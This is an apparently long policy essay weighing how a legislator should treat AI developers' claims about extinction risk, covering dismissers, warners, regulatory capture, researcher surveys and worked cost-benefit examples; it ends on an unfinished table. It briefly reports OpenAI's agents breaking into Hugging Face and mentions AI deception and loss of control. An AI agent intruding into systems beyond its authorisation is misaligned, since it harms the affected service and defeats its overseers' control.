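Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI developers use. He told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that it only processed data, which could also be said of a brain. Yet he has said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. A law requiring this would be stricter than the legislator's bill. He has opposed state AI laws, preferring a single federal rule, and has criticised limits on chip exports to China. In January 2026 he complained that talk of doom was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer.

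Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. By April 2024 he claimed only that nothing the field would build in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. The Future of Life Institute also reports that he called deception by AI a "longer-term theoretical" risk but granted that worries about bioweapons made sense. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has since gone further. He warned in November 2026 that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI, and Common Dreams reports that he urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. Wang's statements don't establish what Zuckerberg now believes.

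Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped". In 2023 he said AI tools were much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Someone who put the chance of destruction at 10% could agree with the 2023 remark, and a 10% chance was enough to justify the bill in the earlier example.

| Person | Main interests in AI | Position on rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
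| LeCun | AMI Labs; Meta until late 2025 | Opposes limits on research and open models, accepts product standards |
| Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz's investments | Opposes mandatory testing before release |
| Ng | AI Fund; Amazon board | Opposed SB 1047, would regulate applications |
| Huang | Nvidia | Opposes state AI laws and some export limits, prefers federal rules |
| Zuckerberg | Meta | Meta lobbied against SB 1047 and wants federal law to override state AI laws |
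| Bezos | Amazon; a stake in AMI Labs | Not known for a position on any AI bill |

### Impossible, distant, unknowable or distracting

Developers who dismiss extinction risk often conflate four claims, each of which supports a different policy: that extinction by AI is impossible, that it is far off, that nobody can estimate its probability, and that talking about it distracts from present harms.

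If extinction is impossible, p is zero and there is no reason to adopt rules to prevent it. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster and Huang's comparison of it to a microwave suggest this view. It is the hardest of the four to defend, because it has to hold for every system anyone will ever build. LeCun doesn't go quite that far, since he says safety depends on proper standards.

If extinction is far off, governments can wait, provided they watch for signs of danger and prepare a response. Ng expressed this view in his remark about Mars. LeCun did too in 2024, when he said, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, that worries about superintelligence should wait until somebody has at least "a hint of a design" for a machine cleverer than a cat. How sure the legislator must be before she waits depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, the bill broke even at a p of 2.5%. If a system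 capable of ending humanity would have a 10% chance of doing so without the bill, she should wait only if she thinks the chance of such a system arriving while the bill would be in force is below 25%. Zuckerberg's 2024 assurance covered a single year, and many laws take longer than that to pass and take effect.

The claim that nobody can estimate the risk has better support. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasters have no record of similar events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate, so their percentages are guesses that look like measurements. The Breakthrough Journal essay calls on analysts to trace the steps by which AI would cause a catastrophe. Its writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. These arguments support rules that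 make sense across a wide range of probabilities, especially rules that produce information, such as outside testing and incident reports. An adviser who calls the risk unknowable can't consistently treat it as zero or negligible, because that would also be an estimate.

The last claim is about attention and could be true even if p were 10%. The Future of Life Institute quotes Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, calling warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics". He thinks the biggest near-term danger is AI's influence on how people think and vote, which would call for strict rules on persuasion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reading about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe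 but no less worried about immediate harms. Distraction may still be a problem among legislators, because a parliament's time is more limited than a reader's capacity for worry.

All four claims are compatible with strict regulation on other grounds. A September 2026 column in GZERO Media tells readers to keep saving for retirement because the case for an AI apocalypse is vague. But it also calls for an independent international body to govern AI, modelled on a central bank, and warns of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons. The legislator can ask a developer who dismisses extinction risk which rules on hacking or fraud he would support. If he opposes all of those too, his view of extinction does little to explain his position on regulation.

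### Whether interest explains the dismissal

All six men have money in companies that could lose from strict rules. In the earlier illustration, a reassurance from an interested developer had a likelihood ratio of only 1.19. At least one has reportedly had regulators in mind when discussing the risk. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014, with LeCun present, to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

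The six are also not independent of one another. LeCun worked for Zuckerberg for twelve years. Andreessen joined Facebook's board in 2008, and Ng joined the board of Bezos's company in 2024. Bezos and Nvidia both invested in LeCun's AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its first round. These links don't prove that anyone adjusted his opinion to suit a partner, but agreement among people with such ties is weaker evidence than agreement among six strangers.

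However, LeCun's doubts about language models deserve more credit than his views on extinction. He called LLMs a dead end while his employer was spending heavily on them, so the claim went against his interests. It no longer does, since AMI Labs would have little purpose if LLMs led to superintelligence. His dismissal of extinction suited Meta and also suits AMI Labs, so his change of employer doesn't show whether he would keep that view if it went against his interests.

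LeCun in turn attributes the warnings to self-interest. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, he accused Dario Amodei in November 2026 of hyping dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". Anyone can download and run such models. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" on them, though he has warned since 2023 that a company can't monitor or withdraw a powerful model after releasing it openly. LeCun also told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If so, a chief executive who talks that way loses customers, which makes him more credible. The two accusations are consistent only if Amodei expects to gain more from weaker competition than he loses in sales.

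The best reply to the charge that developers dismiss extinction risk out of self-interest is that some academics with no AI company to protect also doubt the risk. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against the existential threat alongside LeCun in a public debate in Toronto in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Hussein Abbass, quoted earlier, considers the percentages given for extinction risk unscientific. Academics have reputations to defend, and surveys find that AI researchers disagree widely, but a wish to protect a company from regulation can't explain these academics' views.

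A legislator can consult other people who share Huang's and Andreessen's doubts about extinction, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, and she may get different advice from them. Their agreement doesn't make Huang or Andreessen more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting access to powerful models, but they want governments to gather evidence and require incident reports. A developer who cites their doubts about extinction to oppose a disclosure law leaves out the policies they support.

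### Capability forecasts on both sides

Nobody has a track record on extinction, but several dismissers and warners have made predictions about AI that came due.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No LLM will learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong: LLMs soon answered such questions |
| LeCun, March 2023 | Errors will pile up and ruin long answers from LLMs | Wrong so far: LLMs write long working programs |
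| Huang, 2023 | AI that can reason is two to three years away | Too slow: OpenAI released a reasoning model in September 2024 |
| Zuckerberg, April 2024 | Nothing built in the next year will come close to posing an existential risk | Apparently right |
| Musk, November 2014 | Something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, ten at most | No such disaster by 2024 |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years | Wrong: hospitals still needed them |
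| Musk, July 2020 | AI will be vastly smarter than humans in under five years | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Too fast: Anthropic reported that share for its own code in September 2026 |

LeCun supported his 2023 forecast with a calculation. If each word-sized piece of an answer has a probability e of going irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n pieces stays right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 500, that is 0.7%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If the model corrects 19 of every 20 mistakes, e falls to 0.05% and the chance of a correct answer rises to 78%. LeCun seems to have partly changed his position. In Seoul he said that today's AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development.

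The table is a selection of well-known forecasts, and people remember spectacular misses better than dull successes. A fair comparison would need every forecast each person has made. The selection does suggest that LeCun has underestimated language models and that Musk has repeatedly expected too much too soon.

To see what such errors imply for extinction risk, the legislator can split p into k, the chance that someone builds a system capable of ending humanity in the period that concerns her, and h, the chance that the system does so if someone builds it:

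p = k × h

The dismisser in the first table had a p of 0.01%, which he might have reached by putting both k and h at 1%. Suppose his record on capability is so poor that she raises k to 50%. His p is then 0.5%, and the bill's benefit is 0.005 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 1, well below its cost of 5. He can be badly wrong about the pace of AI and still oppose the bill without contradicting himself, because he also thinks a capable system would probably be harmless. With k at 50%, the bill breaks even when h is 5%. LeCun's mistakes about LLMs are a reason to distrust his timetable, but they are weak evidence about whether fixed objectives would keep a machine safe.

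The mistakes of those who warn about extinction are limited in the same way. Musk's missed deadlines are a reason to doubt his next one, and so to lower k for the near future, but they don't make a superintelligent system any safer when it arrives.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's index includes an indicator for whether company leaders publicly recognise that AI could do catastrophic harm, and how often, specifically and prominently they talk about it. This indicator isn't graded separately. It is one of ten under information sharing, and the seven outside experts who graded the index's domains could each decide how much weight to give it. In July 2026 Anthropic got a B+ in that domain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, xAI a D and Mistral a D-. Earlier that year xAI's leader, Elon Musk, told a jury that AI "could kill us all", so the company's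 D can't mean that he dismisses the risk.

The indicator counts acknowledging the risk as a merit, so a chief executive who published excellent evidence that the risk was negligible could expect a poor grade. The grades therefore don't help decide who is right about p.

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the issue. Its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) describes the institute's work as steering technology "away from extreme large-scale risks". The institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Endorsing that statement is another of the ten indicators, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's policy. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. That may well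 be true of financial conflicts, but one reviewer, David Krueger, initiated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction.

The quotations the institute collected are more useful to a legislator than the grades. The previous edition found that Meta's leaders rarely addressed extreme risks. The July 2026 edition notes that Meta has emphasised catastrophe more since it reorganised its leadership in 2025, and it drops LeCun's statements because he had left. Changes in personnel therefore explain at least part of Meta's change in tone.

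### Trump's dismissal

President Trump's dismissal of extinction risk in September 2026 matters because he can sign or veto a bill regulating AI. He doesn't build AI and gave no technical argument, so his answer is hardly evidence about p. If he was relying on developers' advice, treating his opinion as separate evidence would count theirs twice.

He did offer a figure relevant to C, putting the American lead over China at about a year, according to Constantin. If outside testing delayed each release by two months while development continued, the lead would shorten by about two months in total, not by two months for each model. Someone who feared extinction could still agree with Trump about whether that is too much of the lead to give up.

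## Developers who warn of extinction and ask for rules

A developer who says his own product could kill everyone appears to be speaking against his interest, which would make him more credible than a colleague who calls it safe. Critics answer that the warning does him no harm and may even make him money. If they are right, the warning is much weaker evidence of danger than it seems, and legislators should discount it as they would a developer's assurance that the product is safe.

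### How a warning could pay

The simplest charge against these developers is that their warnings are advertising. A product that could destroy humanity must be powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology able to end civilisation can surely handle a few work emails.

Other critics say the warnings are a distraction because they leave committees less time to discuss surveillance, discrimination and the electricity that data centres use. Rules on those issues would cost the companies money now.

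Others suspect regulatory capture. Suppose a law requires every developer to run tests that cost $10 million per model. Testing one model would take 0.05% of a large company's $20 billion revenue, but two thirds of a start-up's $15 million. If start-ups gave up and $50 million of their business went to the large company, it would gain $40 million after paying for the tests, before the cost of serving the new customers.

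| Charge | What the warner gains | What the charge predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | Buyers and investors think the product is powerful | Warnings get louder when a company needs money, and other sellers of AI copy them |
| Distraction | Legislators neglect present harms | Concern about present harms falls as concern about extinction rises |
| Capture | Smaller rivals struggle to comply | Large developers ask for costly rules that cover everyone and resist rules that cover only themselves |

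Critics often make all three charges at once, but a company that wants to distract legislators hopes for no new rules, while one that wants to capture the regulator needs some. A company could pursue both aims by proposing light rules on future systems in place of strict rules on present ones.

### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This happens because each company has more at stake than each household. If a rule costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and five companies share the proceeds, each company gains $100 million a year. A company will pay lobbyists to get that rule, but no household will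 pay one to save $5. Capture doesn't require bribery, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that it often works through the industry's greater expertise, people who move between companies and regulators, and influence over what gets discussed.

Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Regulators have to guess how fast and in what direction technology will develop, and they lack the expertise and resources to cover emerging technologies fully. This is one reason they ask the industry's own experts for advice. Officials who depend on a company for facts will struggle to check them, and the leading AI companies can afford to hire the engineers who might otherwise have helped officials do so.

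Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the right to sue for damages. That may be good advice about defamation by chatbots, but it is no use against extinction, because lawsuits come after the harm and no one would be left to sue.

Stigler's theory also allows for a captured government that regulates lightly, because an industry may prefer no rules at all. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation of AI, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly for fear of capture, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather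 than sought new ones to keep rivals out. So a company that loudly asks for costly rules is not behaving as most of the experts interviewed would expect of a company seeking capture. If it has captured the government, the evidence is more likely to be in what the rules leave out.

### The critics' evidence

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, argues that AI companies protect themselves in a new way, by talking up future threats so that present harms seem small. He contrasts this with the strategy of several American cigarette companies, whose heads met in New York in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking. They chose to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries copied them.

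Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's words and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

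This sequence is what one would expect if the distraction charge were true, but also if ChatGPT had alarmed people in early 2023 and ordinary lobbying had then weakened the Act. The tobacco comparison is also awkward for Kayser-Bril, because cigarette makers cast doubt on evidence of harm, which is closer to what dismissers do. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. If no other industry has protected itself by exaggerating how deadly its product is, that is some reason to doubt that the AI industry is doing so.

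*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, a September 2026 Associated Press report that ran in the Los Angeles Times, has better evidence because some of it comes from former insiders. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction was again drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems that are killing people now. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, said the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" with safety as the reason. In his account, they attract investors, chipmakers and cloud providers by looking like the safest bet, so they can protect themselves from competitors without a law.

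The most damaging criticism came from Conrad Stosz, who used to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US agency that tests models which companies submit voluntarily. He observed that the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency. Someone who expects a catastrophe should want an evaluator they can't fire. In the companies' defence, President Trump had rejected new rules, and OpenAI presented private auditors as what the industry needs if the government won't regulate. Stosz also has an interest, since he now works for Transluce, a lab that evaluates models.

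A company's safety work can become an argument against a law, because a legislator who sees a thick safety report may conclude that she needn't act. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's 2025 conference paper *Anti-Regulatory AI*, subtitled "How 'AI Safety' is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight". Deepak P. warned in *AI Safety* (2024) that the term could give exploitative systems a "veneer of safety". Both criticisms concern how companies use the word "safety", and they could be right even if everyone who uses it fears extinction.

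AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* gives the broadest count of corporate capture. It found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of capture in 100 articles published around the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. That is a high count for so few articles, but reporters covering a summit look for lobbyists, and a case can fit a pattern without having changed any law.

### Alexander's reply

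Scott Alexander answered all three charges in October 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and called them "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the large companies are just as worried, that the leaders now warning of extinction gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander isn't neutral either, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may destroy humanity, with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an advocacy group. But he has no AI company to promote, and much of his evidence is easy to check.

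The most prominent outsiders Alexander cites are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but by his own account Hinton worked at Google until 2023. This hardly weakens the example, since Hinton quit to warn people. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit. He later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

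The evidence about company leaders predates their companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long written debate on the danger of superintelligence when, according to Alexander, he did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and suggested national or international oversight. Alexander says Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time, but Musk had already invested in DeepMind. He had little to gain on that investment from such a remark, though, because Google had bought DeepMind by then.

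Altman's record is the most useful to both sides. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and called for governments to regulate it. Ideally, he added, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". The warning is good evidence that his fear predated his company. The comment about good and bad guys shows that even then the regulation he had in mind would favour some developers over others, and founders usually see themselves as the good guys. Alexander also cites Altman's remark in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. Garrison Lovely, in The Obsolete Newsletter, says Altman was already co-founding OpenAI by then, so this remark is weaker evidence of what he thought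 before he had a stake.

### The AI Impacts survey

Alexander's claim that unaffiliated experts are just as worried is based mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

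Survey respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each answered one of three versions of the question, assigned at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the previous round, gives the wording. One version named "future AI advances" as the cause, another named human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third named AI advances within the next 100 years. In the latest round, 1,489 people answered the question. Their mean estimate was 18%, the median was 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%.

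Alexander reports the headline figure correctly, but the question covers permanent loss of control as well as death. Someone could give 10% to the two outcomes combined while thinking extinction alone much less likely. The answers also vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything", which is fair if a legislator wants a number for p. The disagreement doesn't affect Alexander's argument, which requires only that many people with nothing to sell are worried.

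The low response rate would matter if worried researchers were more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely, the true share of researchers who would give at least 10% would be about 34% instead of 51%, which is still a third of the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the bias is much smaller than that. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else that year. AI Impacts is defending its own survey and has ties to people who work on extinction risk, but a critic could repeat these checks on the data.

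Respondents' forecasts also depend heavily on wording. They gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, they gave 2098. These dates ought to be similar, and the 56-year gap is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a measurement. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was one of the articles that criticized the 2023 round.

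The survey doesn't show that outsiders are just as worried as insiders. According to Portfolio, staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. In 2023 the medians for respondents from industry and from universities were both at least 5%, but they could still differ a lot.

An older result supports Alexander's argument better than the one he cites. In 2016 the median researcher already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, the same as in 2023. Anthropic did not exist in 2016 and OpenAI had nothing to sell, so their publicity can't have produced that estimate.

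The survey also bears on whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's other dangers. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, no single danger dominated their worries about the years to 2030, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Years of talk about extinction have evidently not made experts ignore other dangers, but legislators may be easier to distract.

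Concern about extinction also does not determine what researchers want done. In December 2024, 34% of surveyed researchers said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress and 29% said the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents to a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys are too different to show how much opinion changed between them.

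### Chief executives who play the risk down

Warnings of extinction presumably don't help sell AI, since the companies with the most to sell rarely make them. In December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were in technology, Lovely reviewed the public statements of the largest technology firms' leaders. He found only one current leader, Musk, who said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to shareholders about AI's benefits and did not mention extinction, and Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but avoided the question of extinction. Nvidia's chief executive compared AI to a microwave oven, and the company's value had grown about eightfold in two years.

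This is strong evidence against the advertising charge as a description of the whole industry, but it is less informative about capture. A chipmaker gains nothing from a rule that reduces the number of companies buying chips, and Apple wasn't competing to build the most advanced models. The companies that could gain from such a rule are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders gave the warnings.

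Lovely also found that leaders who once warned of extinction became more cheerful as their companies grew. In November 2023, six months after signing the statement that called reducing the risk of extinction a priority, Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction. Amodei, whom Lovely thinks more worried than the others, published a long essay about AI's benefits that October. Lovely attributes this change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. If he is right, commercial pressure in those years pushed leaders to sound reassuring, and warnings made despite it deserved some credit.

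A reader of Lovely's article made the best case for suspicion, arguing that OpenAI's early devotion to safety helped it attract money and support, and that Altman played down the danger once that became more profitable. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, though he thinks Altman believed what he wrote in 2015. Altman's return to warnings in 2026, with a stock market listing in prospect, fits the same pattern, but it could also be a response to his company's own agents breaking into Hugging Face that July.

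Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb is the weakest of his three, though it has some merit. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals could cite computer security or the protection of children, without telling the public that its product might kill them. But a strategy that hurts the industry can still help one firm. If customers fear AI, they may spend less on it overall but still prefer the supplier that seems most careful.

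### What sincerity leaves open

Alexander's evidence is enough to refute the claim that executives invented a danger they don't believe in, but it doesn't show that the rules they now propose are unselfish. A person can believe for a decade that AI may kill everyone, start a company, and then conclude that the best rules for humanity are ones his company can accept.

Economists use the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how sincere and selfish people end up supporting the same rule. In the American South, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed the legal shops. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI and casts the safety advocates as the Baptists. The founder of an AI company can play both roles, sincerely believing a rule is needed and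 also profiting from it.

A warner's long record of worry is evidence that his p in the earlier inequality is honest, but it is little evidence about r, the share of the risk that his preferred rule would remove. Suppose he puts p at 10% and supports a version of the testing bill in which each company picks its own evaluator. He thinks the bill would remove 20% of the risk, for a benefit of 20. Independent engineers think a hand-picked evaluator would miss most problems, so the bill would remove only 2%. By their estimate, the benefit is 0.10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2, which is below the cost of 5, and the legislator should ask for a stronger bill even if she fully trusts his p.

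Amodei's record is evidence of a little more than sincerity. In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, already wanted AI developers to cooperate so that they wouldn't neglect safety in a race. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of companies working with an international body similar to NATO. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. So the general idea in Amodei's September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", is older than Anthropic, and OpenAI did not welcome it. The details, such as who picks the evaluators, are recent and are the most likely to reflect Anthropic's interests.

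### Why build it?

On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accused its signatories of inconsistency in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those who ran companies should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. If the signatories thought the danger was some way off, more urgent harms should come first. The essay also warned against "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and then be trusted as the firefighters.

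The dilemma was a good one in 2023, when most signatories probably thought the danger was distant. Its gap is that a danger can be too distant to justify closing a data centre today and still require so much time to prepare that work should start now. The argument about power doesn't depend on the dilemma and has held up better. That argument was that the rules industry leaders were proposing would further entrench those leaders, however distant the danger was.

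Developers who warn of extinction usually defend their work by saying that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the same thing. This argument can be sound. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if a careful company stays out, and the company's safety research would cut it by a fifth, to 8%. Joining would then save many lives in expectation. But another competitor also makes the others hurry. If that raises the 8% risk by a third, to 10.7%, the careful company has made extinction more likely. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people who estimate them for a living have a financial stake in the answer.

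The argument is also self-serving, though its users rarely dwell on this. A worried engineer can use it to justify doing the most interesting and best-paid work available to him. Every company can use it too, because each can name a rival it considers worse. Musk helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google, and Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic because he didn't trust OpenAI, so each attempt at caution added another company to the race.

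SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced it. His colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop on their own. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, so the series can't show how common such views are.

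A developer who warns of extinction may defend building AI by saying that someone worse would build it otherwise. This is a reason not to stop alone, but it would not apply under a law that bound every developer. A developer who believes his own warning should therefore want such a law, even if it burdened his company more than its rivals. His company's lobbying record is better evidence of whether he wants one than his essays are.

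### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of playing down how powerful their systems would become.

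These last two claims contradict the charge that the warnings are advertising. If Coxon is right, developers give the public a milder warning than they give colleagues, whereas an advertiser would do the reverse. His word carries weight because he gave it at a financial cost, which Alexander thinks was probably millions of dollars in shares. Kokotajlo had taken a similar risk in 2024, when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI even though refusing could have cost him $2 million.

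A sacrifice on that scale is very good evidence that Coxon believes what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right. Companies with thousands of employees will always have some who are far more frightened than the rest, and those are the ones who resign in public. Someone who leaves because he finds the fears silly just takes another job, and no newspaper reports it. Kokotajlo also says he counselled Coxon before Coxon resigned, which is natural between two people with the same worry but means their testimony isn't fully independent.

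The episode did little harm to Coxon's former employers. According to the Associated Press, they treated his post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety work, although he had called for a pause. Serazio counts even Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". That may be so, but if a warning counts as advertising whatever the speaker wants and whatever he gives up to make it, calling it advertising doesn't help readers judge whether to believe him. Kokotajlo complained more specifically that the companies' talk was weakening the public's will to act.

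### The stock market

In the weeks after Coxon left, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November. Rolfes thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the listings and politicians before the midterm elections. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

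A warning of extinction could raise or lower a company's share price. Suppose a chief executive's warning convinces investors that the technology is worth 5% more than they thought, but also creates a 10% chance of a law that halves the company's value. The company's expected value is then 1.05 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.9975 of what it was, a slight loss. If the chance of such a law were 5%, the expected value would rise by about 2%. A company that asked for regulation but expected none would expect to gain the full 5%. Companies may have had reason to expect none in the autumn of 2026, when the president was calling talk of risks to humanity a "hoax".

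Timing doesn't settle whether the warnings are advertising either. They grew louder as the listings approached, as would be expected of advertising, but also after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a researcher resigned with a post that millions of people read. Amodei's worries in 2013 can't have been prompted by a listing thirteen years later, though the listing could have influenced how often he later mentioned them and to whom.

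Going public changes how much credit a company's warnings deserve. American law makes a company liable if its listing documents leave out important risks, so a paragraph about catastrophe in such a document is partly the lawyers' work and shouldn't count as candour. Once the shares trade, an unscripted warning can cost the chief executive and his staff money the same day. If Anthropic's leaders keep warning while the price falls, they will deserve more credit than they did before November. In early December it was too soon to tell whether they would.

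The listing also gives Anthropic's employees a stronger reason to stay and keep quiet, because they can sell their shares on an exchange. Their silence is now weaker evidence that they aren't worried. Anyone who resigns in protest will give up unvested shares with a published price, so outsiders will be able to calculate the cost instead of guessing, as they had to in Coxon's case.

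## Whether the same policy conclusion rests on the same reasons

Three developers who oppose a bill may agree on nothing else. If so, each gives a legislator reasons to doubt the other two, and counting how many oppose the bill could overstate the case against it.

### A majority for every premise

Suppose a rule against extinction risk is justified only if extinction would be a loss, the risk is substantial, and the rule would reduce such a risk without unacceptable downsides. A successionist denies only the first of these claims, someone who dismisses the risk denies only the second, and a critic of this particular rule denies only the third.

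| Adviser | Extinction would be a loss | The risk is substantial | The rule would reduce it at acceptable cost | Supports the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
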